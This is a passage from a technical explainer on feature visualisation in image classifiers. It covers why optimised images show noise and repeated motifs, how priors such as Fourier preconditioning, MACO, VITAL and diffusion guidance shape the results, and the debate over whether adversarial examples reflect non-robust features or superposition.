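Yosinski and colleagues suggested how the learned weights could add to the noise. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency detail, so first-layer kernels that match coarse edges respond more strongly than those that match fine ones. In their measurements, the five lowest-frequency edge kernels had an average response of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones.

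The second layer may need larger weights for the weak, high-frequency signals to use them alongside the low-frequency ones. These weights would also multiply the gradient during backpropagation, so the optimiser would change fine detail more than coarse detail. Yosinski and colleagues called this explanation tentative. They had measured the responses, but the explanation also depends on the larger second-layer weights, which they assumed.

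Networks trained to resist adversarial examples provide better evidence. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), high-frequency patterns appear less often in images optimised for these networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen a related change in a small digit classifier. After they trained it on adversarial examples, its first-layer weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

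Different training can make the noise weaker or stronger, even though Muzellec and colleagues concluded that the high frequencies in ResNet-50's gradients come from max pooling and not from training. Noise in the untrained network shows only that the architecture can produce it without training. In VGG-16, the trained network's gradients had slightly less high-frequency detail than the untrained network's. These experiments do not show how much of the noise in any particular optimised image comes from the architecture and how much comes from training.

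In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave much the same diagnosis, but acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form. Strided convolutions and pooling seemed to be an important part of the explanation, and the patterns seemed closely related to adversarial examples. Carefully tuning the step size did not get rid of the noise. When the optimisation ran long enough, some of what a neuron really detects tended to appear as well, but the noise still dominated.

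They also found that how an optimiser measures distance affects the result. If a step is limited by the largest change to any one pixel, the best direction is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used, which moves every pixel by the same amount. This adds more high-frequency detail than following the plain gradient, even with the same network and objective. Some of the noise therefore comes from the optimiser treating pixels as separate, equally adjustable numbers.

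### Objectives that count copies

Optimised images can repeat a motif because each copy increases the objective. A convolution uses the same kernel at every position, so a motif that produces a strong response in one corner will produce much the same response in another. Whether a second copy increases the objective depends on how the objective combines these responses. The table compares four common objectives.

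| Objective | What the optimiser raises | What a second copy of a motif adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's response at one position | Nothing, if it lies outside the area that affects that position |
| Channel | One channel's responses, summed over all positions | About as much as the first copy |
| Logit | One label's raw score | In ResNet-50, about as much as the first copy |
| Probability | One label's softmax value | An increase only if it helps the label more than its rivals |

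Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* came from the channel objective, which sums a channel's activations over all positions. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so optimisation pushes the part of the image around each position towards the motif at the same time. Twenty well-separated copies give about twenty times the total of one. The objective therefore favours repeated patterns, and their presence in an image doesn't show that the channel responds only to repeated things.

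A neuron objective includes the activation at only one position, so pixels that cannot affect that position have a gradient of exactly zero. Copies of a motif elsewhere in the image therefore don't automatically raise the objective. Motifs can still repeat, because a neuron deep in the network draws on a large area of the image and may respond to a repeated texture within it.

Repeating a motif can raise a label's logit in ResNet-50, much as it raises a channel objective, because the network averages each final channel over 7 by 7 positions. Suppose a motif produces a response of 10 at one of a channel's 49 positions and the response is 0 at the others. The channel's average is 10/49, or about 0.2. If the motif appears at twenty positions, the average is 200/49, or about 4.1. If the label's weight for this channel is 1, the nineteen extra copies raise the label's logit by about 3.9. If the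 other logits stay the same, the ratio of the label's softmax value to any other label's rises by a factor of about 48.

Several moderately strong copies are probably easier to produce than a single cell with a response of 200, which would also give an average of 4.1. Training does little to make the classifier penalise copies, since a photograph of twenty foxes is still correctly labelled "fox".

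Averaging also discards the arrangement of the twenty cells, so moving their responses around the grid leaves the logit unchanged. The final stage therefore cannot distinguish an intact animal from scattered parts. Earlier layers can still respond to layout, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image, but no term in the objective penalises extra eyes or a missing body.

The objective also has no term that rewards leaving the background empty. Yosinski and colleagues point out that even when some pixels already show the main object, the gradient for the remaining pixels is generally not zero. The optimiser therefore changes those pixels too, for whatever small increase in the response this gives, and tends to fill the whole canvas.

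### Why AlexNet repeats motifs too

AlexNet feeds its last convolutional grid into three fully connected layers instead of averaging over positions. Each position has its own weights, so a copy of a motif in one corner can affect the confidence more than a copy in another. The pooling calculation therefore cannot explain why many of the images evolved for AlexNet in 2014 repeated a motif, or why erasing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

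Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied repetition in images optimised against a close relative of AlexNet. When they maximised the score for "ostrich", a single gradient step could both strengthen the ostriches already in the image and add fragments of new ones, because the gradient combines the two kinds of change. Earlier methods often produced several ostrich heads without bodies.

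They also started the optimisation from real photographs. In two ostrich examples, the optimiser redrew the birds, and the final images contained more than one. When they started from a photograph of a fish and maximised the score for "fishing reel", the optimiser added more fish but no reels. The copied motif can therefore be something that merely accompanies the labelled object. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often copying occurs.

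Copies probably help because training photographs show the same object in different places. The fully connected layers would then learn positive weights for its parts at many positions, and an optimised image could benefit from several of these weights at once. Nguyen and colleagues observed that images for units in convolutional layers often showed one centred object, while images for fully connected units more often contained several. This fits the explanation, since a fully connected unit receives input from the entire grid.

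In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the parts often fail to form a coherent scene because one label can cover things that look very different, such as whole and sliced peppers in several colours. Nothing restricts the optimiser to one version, so different areas of the image may develop towards different ones. Images with one consistent theme became more common when the researchers started from the average of 15 similar photographs, though they were not sure why this helped.

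### Maximising a logit or a softmax value

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised logits because a class's softmax value can rise when the logits of other classes fall. They also tried maximising the softmax value and found the results "not visually prominent".

The gradient shows how the two targets differ. It is simplest to look at the logarithm of the softmax value, which is highest for the same images:

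∂ ln p_fox/∂x = ∂z_fox/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x

Here z is a logit, p is a softmax value, and the sum covers every label, including "fox". Suppose "fox" and "badger" each have 50% and all other labels are negligible. The right-hand side is then half the difference between the gradients of the two logits. Adding fur that raises both logits equally does not change the softmax value for "fox". Optimising the softmax value therefore favours features that distinguish a fox from the closest competing labels, including patterns that only make the image less like a badger.

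The gradient also shows why softmax might be harder to optimise. The gradient of p is p times the expression above. If 1,000 labels start out equally likely, p is 0.001, so the gradient is very small. It becomes small again as p nears 100%, because the two terms on the right almost cancel. Optimising ln p instead avoids the small gradient at the start, but Olah and colleagues tried this and thought it worked no better than optimising p. That is some evidence that optimisation difficulty isn't the main problem, though they reported it as their experience and gave no measurements.

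A high logit does not guarantee high confidence, or even the right label, because another class's logit may be higher. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested images made by maximising label logits with the method from *Feature Visualization*. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 21.3% of its images, compared with 60.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 17.0% for the vision transformer ViT-L/32. The paper suggests that irrelevant features in the images misled the networks. Because the method also constrains the images, these figures do not show how often unconstrained logit maximisation would produce the intended label. They do show that an image optimised for "fox" may not fool the classifier into labelling it "fox", so the classifier's label has to be checked.

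### Noise and repetition in vision transformers

In research on vision transformers, "artifact" can mean something unrelated to optimised images. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) uses the word for parts of an ordinary photograph's background that wrongly get high scores inside the network.

Images optimised against transformers should have fewer checkerboards, because a standard vision transformer has no max pooling and divides the image into squares that do not overlap. Muzellec and colleagues found that its gradients were smoother than those of convolutional networks and benefited less from having high frequencies removed. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing fine detail from photographs reduced the accuracy of transformers less than that of ResNets.

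Noise still appeared when Ghiasi and colleagues first optimised images for the queries, keys and values, the lists of numbers that determine how self-attention mixes information between squares and what it mixes. High-frequency patterns dominated these images, and it was hard to tell early layers from deep ones. The feed-forward network, another part of each layer, gave much clearer results. It expands each square's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. They suspect that the smaller lists force many features to share the same numbers, a form of superposition. Even for the feed-forward features, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels and applied several random changes to the image.

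*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes similar noise in images optimised against TRIBE v2, a recent system that predicts the activity of brain areas. In this study, TRIBE v2 used visual features from V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video. The researchers optimised images for the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Optimising in colour produced a recognisable face covered with fine texture and tinted pink and teal.

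They also compared starting at full resolution with starting at 64 pixels a side and increasing to 128 and then 256. With full resolution from the start, the predicted response of the face area was 3.59 times the average for the other areas. Starting small raised this to 13.33 times. They attribute this to the optimiser settling on the overall structure before it can add fine texture. Removing pooling from a network evidently does not prevent such texture alone.

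The repetition has a clearer source than the noise, because Ghiasi and colleagues' objective adds up one feature's response over all the squares. It therefore favours copies for the same reason as a channel objective in a convolutional network. The architecture may also encourage copies when the target is a label's logit. The network that Ghiasi and colleagues tested was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet when it used the class token as usual. When they instead calculated the logits from the final vector of a single image square, without retraining, it was still 75.8% accurate on average. They concluded that the last layer spreads information across all the vectors, much like average pooling.

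If so, additional copies of a motif could raise a transformer's logit as they do in ResNet-50. But the mixing weights depend on the image, so the copies may not contribute equally. Ghiasi and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing copies. Görgün and colleagues used two standard methods to optimise images for the labels of ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50, and found highly repetitive patterns for both. Repetition therefore also occurs in networks without a built-in averaging step.

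## How constraints produce recognisable images, and what they add

To get recognisable pictures from activation maximisation, researchers add a prior, a constraint that pushes the image towards the look of natural photographs. However, whatever the prior favours can appear in the image whether or not the network responds to it. *Feature Visualization* describes the options as a spectrum. With no prior, the result is close to an adversarial example. At the other extreme, researchers search a collection of real photographs for those that activate the unit most, instead of optimising an image. These photographs are realistic, but researchers cannot use them to distinguish what the unit detects from whatever always accompanies it.

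Most methods lie between these extremes. They differ mainly in how much information about real images they add, which ranges from a general preference for smoothness to a second network that can already generate images of foxes.

### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The simplest prior is a penalty. Instead of maximising the unit's response f(x) alone, the optimiser maximises

f(x) − λR(x)

where R measures something undesirable in the image and λ sets how much it counts. For total variation, R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so static is costly and a gradual fade is cheap. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. Both also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but keeps sharp boundaries, loses fewer of them.

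Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other constraints. One shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step so a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The other two stop the optimiser from filling the whole image. One of these blanks the faintest pixels, and the other blanks those that contribute least to the response.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step. A pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid then gains little on average, while an eye still raises the score after moving a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* mostly used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. These techniques are still in use. For example, *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

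Every penalty implies an assumption about what images are like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior. A total variation penalty makes smooth images exponentially more probable than rough ones under this prior. A smooth patch in the result may therefore come from the penalty, even if smoothness has no effect on f(x).

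### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which determines where the stripes fall. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into these numbers, and its inverse converts them back. In photographs, a wave with stripes a tenth as wide typically has about a tenth of the magnitude.

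*Feature Visualization* slows the growth of fine detail by having the optimiser adjust a set of numbers z instead of the pixels. The program computes the image as x = F⁻¹(w·z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w is larger for broad waves. Suppose w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one. The program multiplies the gradient by w when passing it back to z, then multiplies the change in z by w again when computing the image. With plain gradient ascent, the broad wave therefore changes 100 times as much as the fine one for the same gradient in the image.

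Rescaling the problem in this way is a form of preconditioning. It doesn't exclude any images or change which ones score highest, but it can change which of those the optimiser reaches. It is unclear whether this counts as a prior. *Feature Visualization* reports that ordinary optimisation kept improving, very slowly, with exponentially more steps, so preconditioning may only reach the same images faster. But preconditioning also reduced high-frequency patterns when all other constraints were off, which suggests that it leads to different images.

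Preconditioning was not enough for some newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* compared ImageNet photographs with images optimised in this way for a vision transformer's logits, and found much more fine detail in the optimised images. Its own method, MACO, replaces the preference for broad waves with a fixed rule. It sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases:

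x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. MACO also adds random noise and takes random crops, which cover a quarter of the image on average.

With random phases, the magnitudes produce only a cloudy texture, so any recognisable shape has to come from the phases, which the optimiser sets by following the network's gradient. Fixing the magnitudes also restricts what an image can show, because an image of a chain-link fence gets the same overall amount of fine detail as an image of something smooth. The MACO paper acknowledges that an informative image, such as one that reveals a misleading cue, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

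The more realistic images also received lower scores from the network. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO's images reached a logit of about 5. Removing the random crops raised this to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs of the same label.

When images were optimised against one ResNet, six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82–97% of those made with MACO and 20–64% of those made with the older Fourier method. Using a different setup, Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 29.4% of the MACO images they had optimised against it at 224 pixels a side. At 1,024 pixels, the researchers judged the images more readable, but the figure fell to 2.1%.

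Applying the same prior to several networks helps show which features of an image come from the network. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) applied MACO's constraint to nine networks, but searched for images that activate the second-to-last layer as little as possible. The images differed considerably with the architecture, the training data and the transformations used in training. The shared constraint cannot explain these differences, although random starting points might account for some of them.

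### Building an image from layers of different sizes

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model trained only to match images with captions, to produce coherent pictures without reference photographs or an image generator. They optimised an image to raise its similarity score for a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

They built the image from many layers, ranging from 1 by 1, which is a single colour, to 224 by 224. The program enlarges every layer Pᵣ to full size and adds them up:

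x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ enlarge(Pᵣ))

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the layers at once. Almost every layer can contribute to a broad patch of orange, but only the finest layers can represent fine-grained noise, so broad patterns grow faster. This resembles Fourier preconditioning, and it also rules out almost no images, because the finest layer alone could produce nearly any image.

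Fort and Whitaker took 100 steps, each time averaging the gradient over 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image and three versions of CLIP, though one version was enough. They compared the results for one example, where optimising the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gave some structure, but a coherent scene appeared only with the layers. Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the layers work so well, and some CLIP models produced poor pictures for no obvious reason.

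They also had to correct for CLIP's tendency to give higher scores to pictures with the caption's content spelled out in writing, so they steered the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Steering away from "multiple exposure" kept several scenes from overlapping in one image. These corrections make better pictures, but they also hide how strongly CLIP responds to written words.

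In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They recorded the activations that a word such as "Jupiter" produces in one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Then they optimised an image to produce a similar vector in the same layer. To measure how recognisable the image was, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, to say what it showed.

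When given a hint about the category, such as "What animal is in the image", GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations in images made for the first layer. Guessing among the four seasons would give about 25%. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. A failure means little, because the optimiser may have missed a better image or the constraints may have ruled one out.

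### Matching the activations of real photographs

VITAL, a method Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes much more from real images. For each label, it starts with 50 training photographs with that label and records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to them. It then optimises an image to produce a similar distribution of responses.

The comparison uses sort-matching. Suppose a channel has four positions and responds to the optimised image with 9, 1, 8 and 7, and to a photograph with 0, 6, 1 and 0. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank. The 9 gets the target 6, the 8 gets 1, and the 7 and the 1 both get 0. The loss is the average squared difference:

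(3² + 7² + 7² + 1²) / 4 = 27

To reduce it, the optimiser must weaken all four responses and nearly remove two of the three strong ones. An image full of copies therefore scores badly unless the photographs are full of copies too. With 50 photographs, VITAL sorts each photograph's list, then averages the sorted lists before pairing. Sorting discards the positions, so within a layer the photographs specify how much of each pattern to draw but not where.

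For a unit inside the network, matching every response would also copy things that merely appear alongside what the unit detects. For example, photographs that activate a unit for ears may also contain grass, which activates other channels. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the unit's response back through the network and assigns each earlier response a share of it. VITAL multiplies the earlier responses by these shares before matching them, which largely removes grass that contributes nothing to the ear unit's response.

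Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five architectures. The table shows how often CLIP picked the intended label from the ImageNet labels. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the tested network had classified correctly.

| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
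| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The tested networks gave the intended label to at least 99.8% of VITAL's images, except ViT-L/32, which did so for 89.6%. These rates are poor evidence of whether the images are recognisable. DenseNet-121 gave the intended label to all of the images from DeepInversion, an older method that directly maximises the label's score, but CLIP recognised only 10% of them. VITAL also did far better than MACO on FID, a common measure of realism, though Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL optimises something close to FID.

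VITAL's images for 90 units inside ResNet-50 activated those units about as strongly as the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. MACO's images activated them less than the photographs did.

VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes and fine structure. Its ResNet-50 images of an ambulance and a Persian cat were poor, and its ViT-L/32 image of a scorpion was hard to make out. Matching only ResNet-50's early layers produced the right colours and textures without the object's shape. Matching deeper layers added shape, but also more high-frequency noise.

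### Borrowing an image generator

The strongest priors use a second network that has learned to produce images. In one common version, a generator g turns a list of numbers z into an image, and the optimiser adjusts z to maximise f(g(z)), so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it is hard to tell which network supplied the details. If a unit responds to any reddish triangle, a generator trained on photographs might turn that triangle into a fox.

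Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it gradually. They look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image according to the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation of the feature under study, and β sets how much the activation counts. If β is 1 and two images are equally probable under p, the one with an activation 2 points higher is about 7.4 times as likely under q. Of all distributions with the same average activation, q has the smallest KL divergence from p. The method, EnergyDPS, samples from q approximately. At each step it predicts the finished image, calculates how changes would affect the activation, and adjusts the current image slightly to increase it.

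They tested it on 100 features of the image network DINOv3. To reduce the effects of superposition, they found these features with a transcoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity through a small number of active features. They tuned three methods to reach similar activations: EnergyDPS, MACO and one that steers a generator with text prompts. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, with the method hidden from them.

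All six people gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but by very different margins. On a scale from 1 to 4, one person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The ratings show that the concepts were clear, but they can't show whether the concepts were right, because the features have no known correct descriptions.

In another experiment, they used CLIP to steer an image towards a fixed text prompt while also steering it towards one feature. As they raised the weight of the prompt, the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the picture's content changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can evidently activate this feature about equally, and the prompt determined which of them appeared. A diffusion prior could have a similar influence. Zhou and colleagues accept that it may favour natural-looking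 explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### Tuning until the pictures look right

Theory rarely determines how much to blur or shift an image, so researchers try settings, look at the pictures and keep what works. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that this is a second optimisation. The program changes the image to raise the unit's response, and the researchers change the program until they can make sense of the image. The essay compares this to trying statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. This tuning is useful for exploration, but it cannot confirm that units learn features people can understand, because researchers respond to an unintelligible picture by tuning further instead of counting it as evidence against the claim.

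Yosinski and colleagues report that they reviewed images from 300 random combinations of settings, settled on four, and hand-picked many of the examples they published. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside a diffusion model, still relies on judging the pictures by eye because there is no accepted metric for human interpretability.

The settings contain far too little information to specify the objects in the images. Some of Yosinski and colleagues' images show beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, and a blur width or pixel threshold doesn't describe a beetle. Choosing 4 combinations of settings out of 300 supplies at most about 28 bits of information, and naming one of 1,000 labels already takes about 10. Picking images by hand supplies more, but it can't produce a beetle if none of the candidates contains one. Most of the structure must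 therefore come from the network's weights.

This resolves the suspicion that tuning created the objects, but selection is still a concern because the rejected settings may have produced patterns that the network also uses and people can't read. It seems fair to conclude, as the essay does, that these pictures show the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

### Does a recognisable picture show that the model knows the object?

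When optimising an image for "fox" produces a recognisable fox, some of the likeness may come from the constraints rather than the classifier. The picture alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned what a fox looks like.

The argument assumes that people can recognise the picture, and for VITAL this mostly holds. Görgün and colleagues tested recognition with 58 participants. When participants saw the label and rated how well the image matched it, VITAL received far more high scores than the other methods, but the label had already told them what to look for. In a harder task, participants described images in their own words, and the researchers measured how close in meaning each description was to the hidden label. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and its 5th percentile was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

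Recognisability is evidence that the network has learned a label only if the network also supplied what people recognise. VITAL is weak evidence of this, because its objective for a label does not include the label's logit, and the label enters only through the choice of reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still gave the intended label to 99.9% of the images. What the images showed therefore depended on the photographs, but ResNet-50's labels did not reflect the change. With reference photographs that ResNet-50 had not seen in training, CLIP still recognised 61.6% of the images. The network's features must be rich enough to transfer a fox from the photographs to a new image, but this does not show that the network could have supplied the fox without them.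 A direct test would be to give VITAL photographs of something that none of the network's labels cover. If the resulting image were recognisable, recognisability could not be evidence that the network had learned the label.

Direct Ascent Synthesis does much better on this test. It uses no photographs, and its preference for broad patterns is the same for every caption, so that preference cannot explain why one caption gives a volcano and another a city at night. That information must come from CLIP or, in the experiments by Wybitul and colleagues, from Gemma. The preference could still determine which parts of the model's knowledge become visible, because it suits volcanoes, which have a broad outline, better than things the model distinguishes by fine texture.

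Even if the network did supply the object, the network may not use all of it to classify. A network could identify jaguars by their spots alone while its weights also hold some information about their legs. Görgün and colleagues saw something like this with "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Their standard method drew the whole mushroom, but when they added relevance weighting, little remained except the cap and the colour associated with its spores. The more recognisable picture included parts that apparently mattered little to ResNet-50's decision. For labels, they describe a trade-off between pictures people can interpret and pictures faithful to the network's reasoning.

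Finally, other images can score just as high as a recognisable fox. CLIP contains enough information to draw a volcano from a caption, yet nearly blank images can outrank real photographs in its search results. If knowing an object means responding to it and not to unrelated patterns, a recognisable picture is evidence only that the classifier responds to the object.

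## What the artifacts show about the features a model has learned

When an optimised image for "fox" fills with orange fur or static, running the image through the classifier is enough to check that it responds to the pattern. Showing that the classifier has learned the pattern, or that it uses the pattern on real images, takes separate evidence, because a network can respond strongly to something that never appeared in its training photographs.

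All three steps seem to hold in a well-known case from Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for various labels, starting from noise and using a prior that favoured similar neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. A preference for smoothness cannot produce arms, so they must have come from the network, which presumably learned them from photographs of people lifting weights.

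Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never been trained on a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm. They offered this as a guess, and did not report counting the training photographs or testing the network on a dumbbell lying on the floor. The arms in the optimised images do not show that the network needs an arm to recognise a dumbbell. An optimiser adds whatever raises the score, even slightly, so it could add an arm even if the network labels a bare dumbbell correctly and only scores it a little higher with an arm.

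With static, it is unclear whether the network learned the pattern at all, since people do not see static in photographs of foxes. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. Static may contain faint patterns that occur in photographs and help predict the label, or it may be a side effect of how networks store other features.

### Learning from patterns people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the patterns are really in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a tiny change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation.

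Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell foxes from badgers. The first is overall colour, which averages +1 for foxes and −1 for badgers, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a faint texture, which averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves, either measurement alone is enough to classify about 84% of the animals correctly, so training for accuracy does not favour colour. But a change of 0.2 turns a typical fox's texture into a typical badger's, while the colour would have to change by 2. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate weighted sum gives texture ten times the weight of colour. Anyone trying to fool this classifier with small changes will therefore alter the texture, and people will not notice the difference.

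To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels looked wrong. For each picture in CIFAR-10, they chose a new label, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network gave the picture that label, and stored the altered picture under the new label. They chose the new labels at random in one version and moved every label on by one in the other, so that every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the usual way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

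A network that learned from the visible animals in the shifted set would label every clean photograph of a cat as a deer, and would get almost nothing right. The network trained on that set got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Training with random labels gave 63.3%, and training on the original set gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

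The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the animals they point to. This is good evidence that a network can learn such patterns from photographs. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network uses them, because the altered sets contained nothing else the new network could learn that would work on clean photographs. In the shifted set, however, the visible animals also predicted the training labels perfectly, and the network still learned a good deal from the invisible patterns.

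The result may also explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. If the patterns are in the photographs, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set, and the first network's adversarial examples more often fooled those that did better on clean photographs.

### Leaks, bugs and shortcuts

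Most of the several published objections to the experiment narrow its conclusion without overturning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a tiny change can add a trace of something visible. Nudging a picture towards "frog" may make it slightly greener, and when the labels are random, even this trace becomes informative. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten features that small changes could not reverse, and it got 23.5% of clean photographs right. The same method got 6.8% on the shifted set, which is below chance. The 63.3% therefore overstates what non-robust features can do, and the 43.7% is better evidence.

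That lower figure depends on how the network is trained and how the images are changed. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 33.4% when they repeated the shifted experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, got 33.2% or 23.7%, depending on how the changes were limited. In the 23.7% run, the new network gave 40.4% of the clean photographs the shifted label, the one suggested by the visible animal.

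Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. These examples were pictures changed so that one network mislabelled them while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still labelled them correctly. The changes fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes made in the usual way fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on a shifted set of such pictures labelled 2.5% of clean photographs correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, because it had learned from the visible animals rather than the changes.

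Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this result in *Discussion and Author Responses* and denied having claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They also used the result to answer Eric Wallace's objection that the new network was simply copying the old one, whose answers matched the labels of all the altered pictures. The labels in Nakkiran's set also match the old network's answers, but a network trained on that set does not reproduce the old network's behaviour on clean photographs.

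How common each kind is depends on how much the attacker may change the picture. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of an attacked ResNet-50 and measured how much each altered CIFAR-10 picture changed the copies' average output. If the output hardly changed, they counted the picture as a bug peculiar to the attacked network. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks changed the average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between two clean pictures with the labels in question. At 8/255, only 0.2% did.

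Bugs are also fragile. Cropping, rotating or recolouring pictures made by Nakkiran's method restored the right label about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

An optimiser that starts from noise can change pixels without such a limit, so it probably finds many patterns that other networks share. This would help explain why many fooling images get the same label from a second network. Crawford and colleagues' measurements do not test this, because they concern small changes to photographs.

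A pattern can predict an image's label while carrying little information about the object shown. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a "non-robust" training set from the features of an ordinary classifier and a "robust" one from those of a network trained to resist small changes. They trained networks on each set by methods that need no labels, such as restoring noisy images, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set gave as little as 31% of the accuracy obtained with the original photographs, in the worst of four training methods. The robust set gave at least 79% with every method.

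Ang Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This is a fair description, and it doesn't contradict the 43.7%. An account of what a classifier responds to should include its shortcuts as much as anything else. But the word "feature" means less than it seems to, because a classifier can learn a pattern that is in the photographs but isn't part of what makes a fox a fox.

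### Several features in the same space

The rival explanation is based on the limited number of features a layer can keep separate. A layer that represents an image with n numbers can keep n features completely separate by giving them directions at right angles to one another. It can store more if the directions are not all at right angles. This is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition works because any real image contains only a few of the features.

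The cost is interference. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum is the interference from all the other features, and it disappears only if their directions are at right angles to vⱼ.

Suppose a layer has two numbers to store seven animals. It can arrange them like the spokes of a wheel, about 51 degrees apart, with fox, badger, deer and hare in that order. If an image contains only a fox, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for "fox" and 0.62 for "badger", because neighbouring spokes point partly in the same direction. The answer is still right because "fox" has the highest reading.

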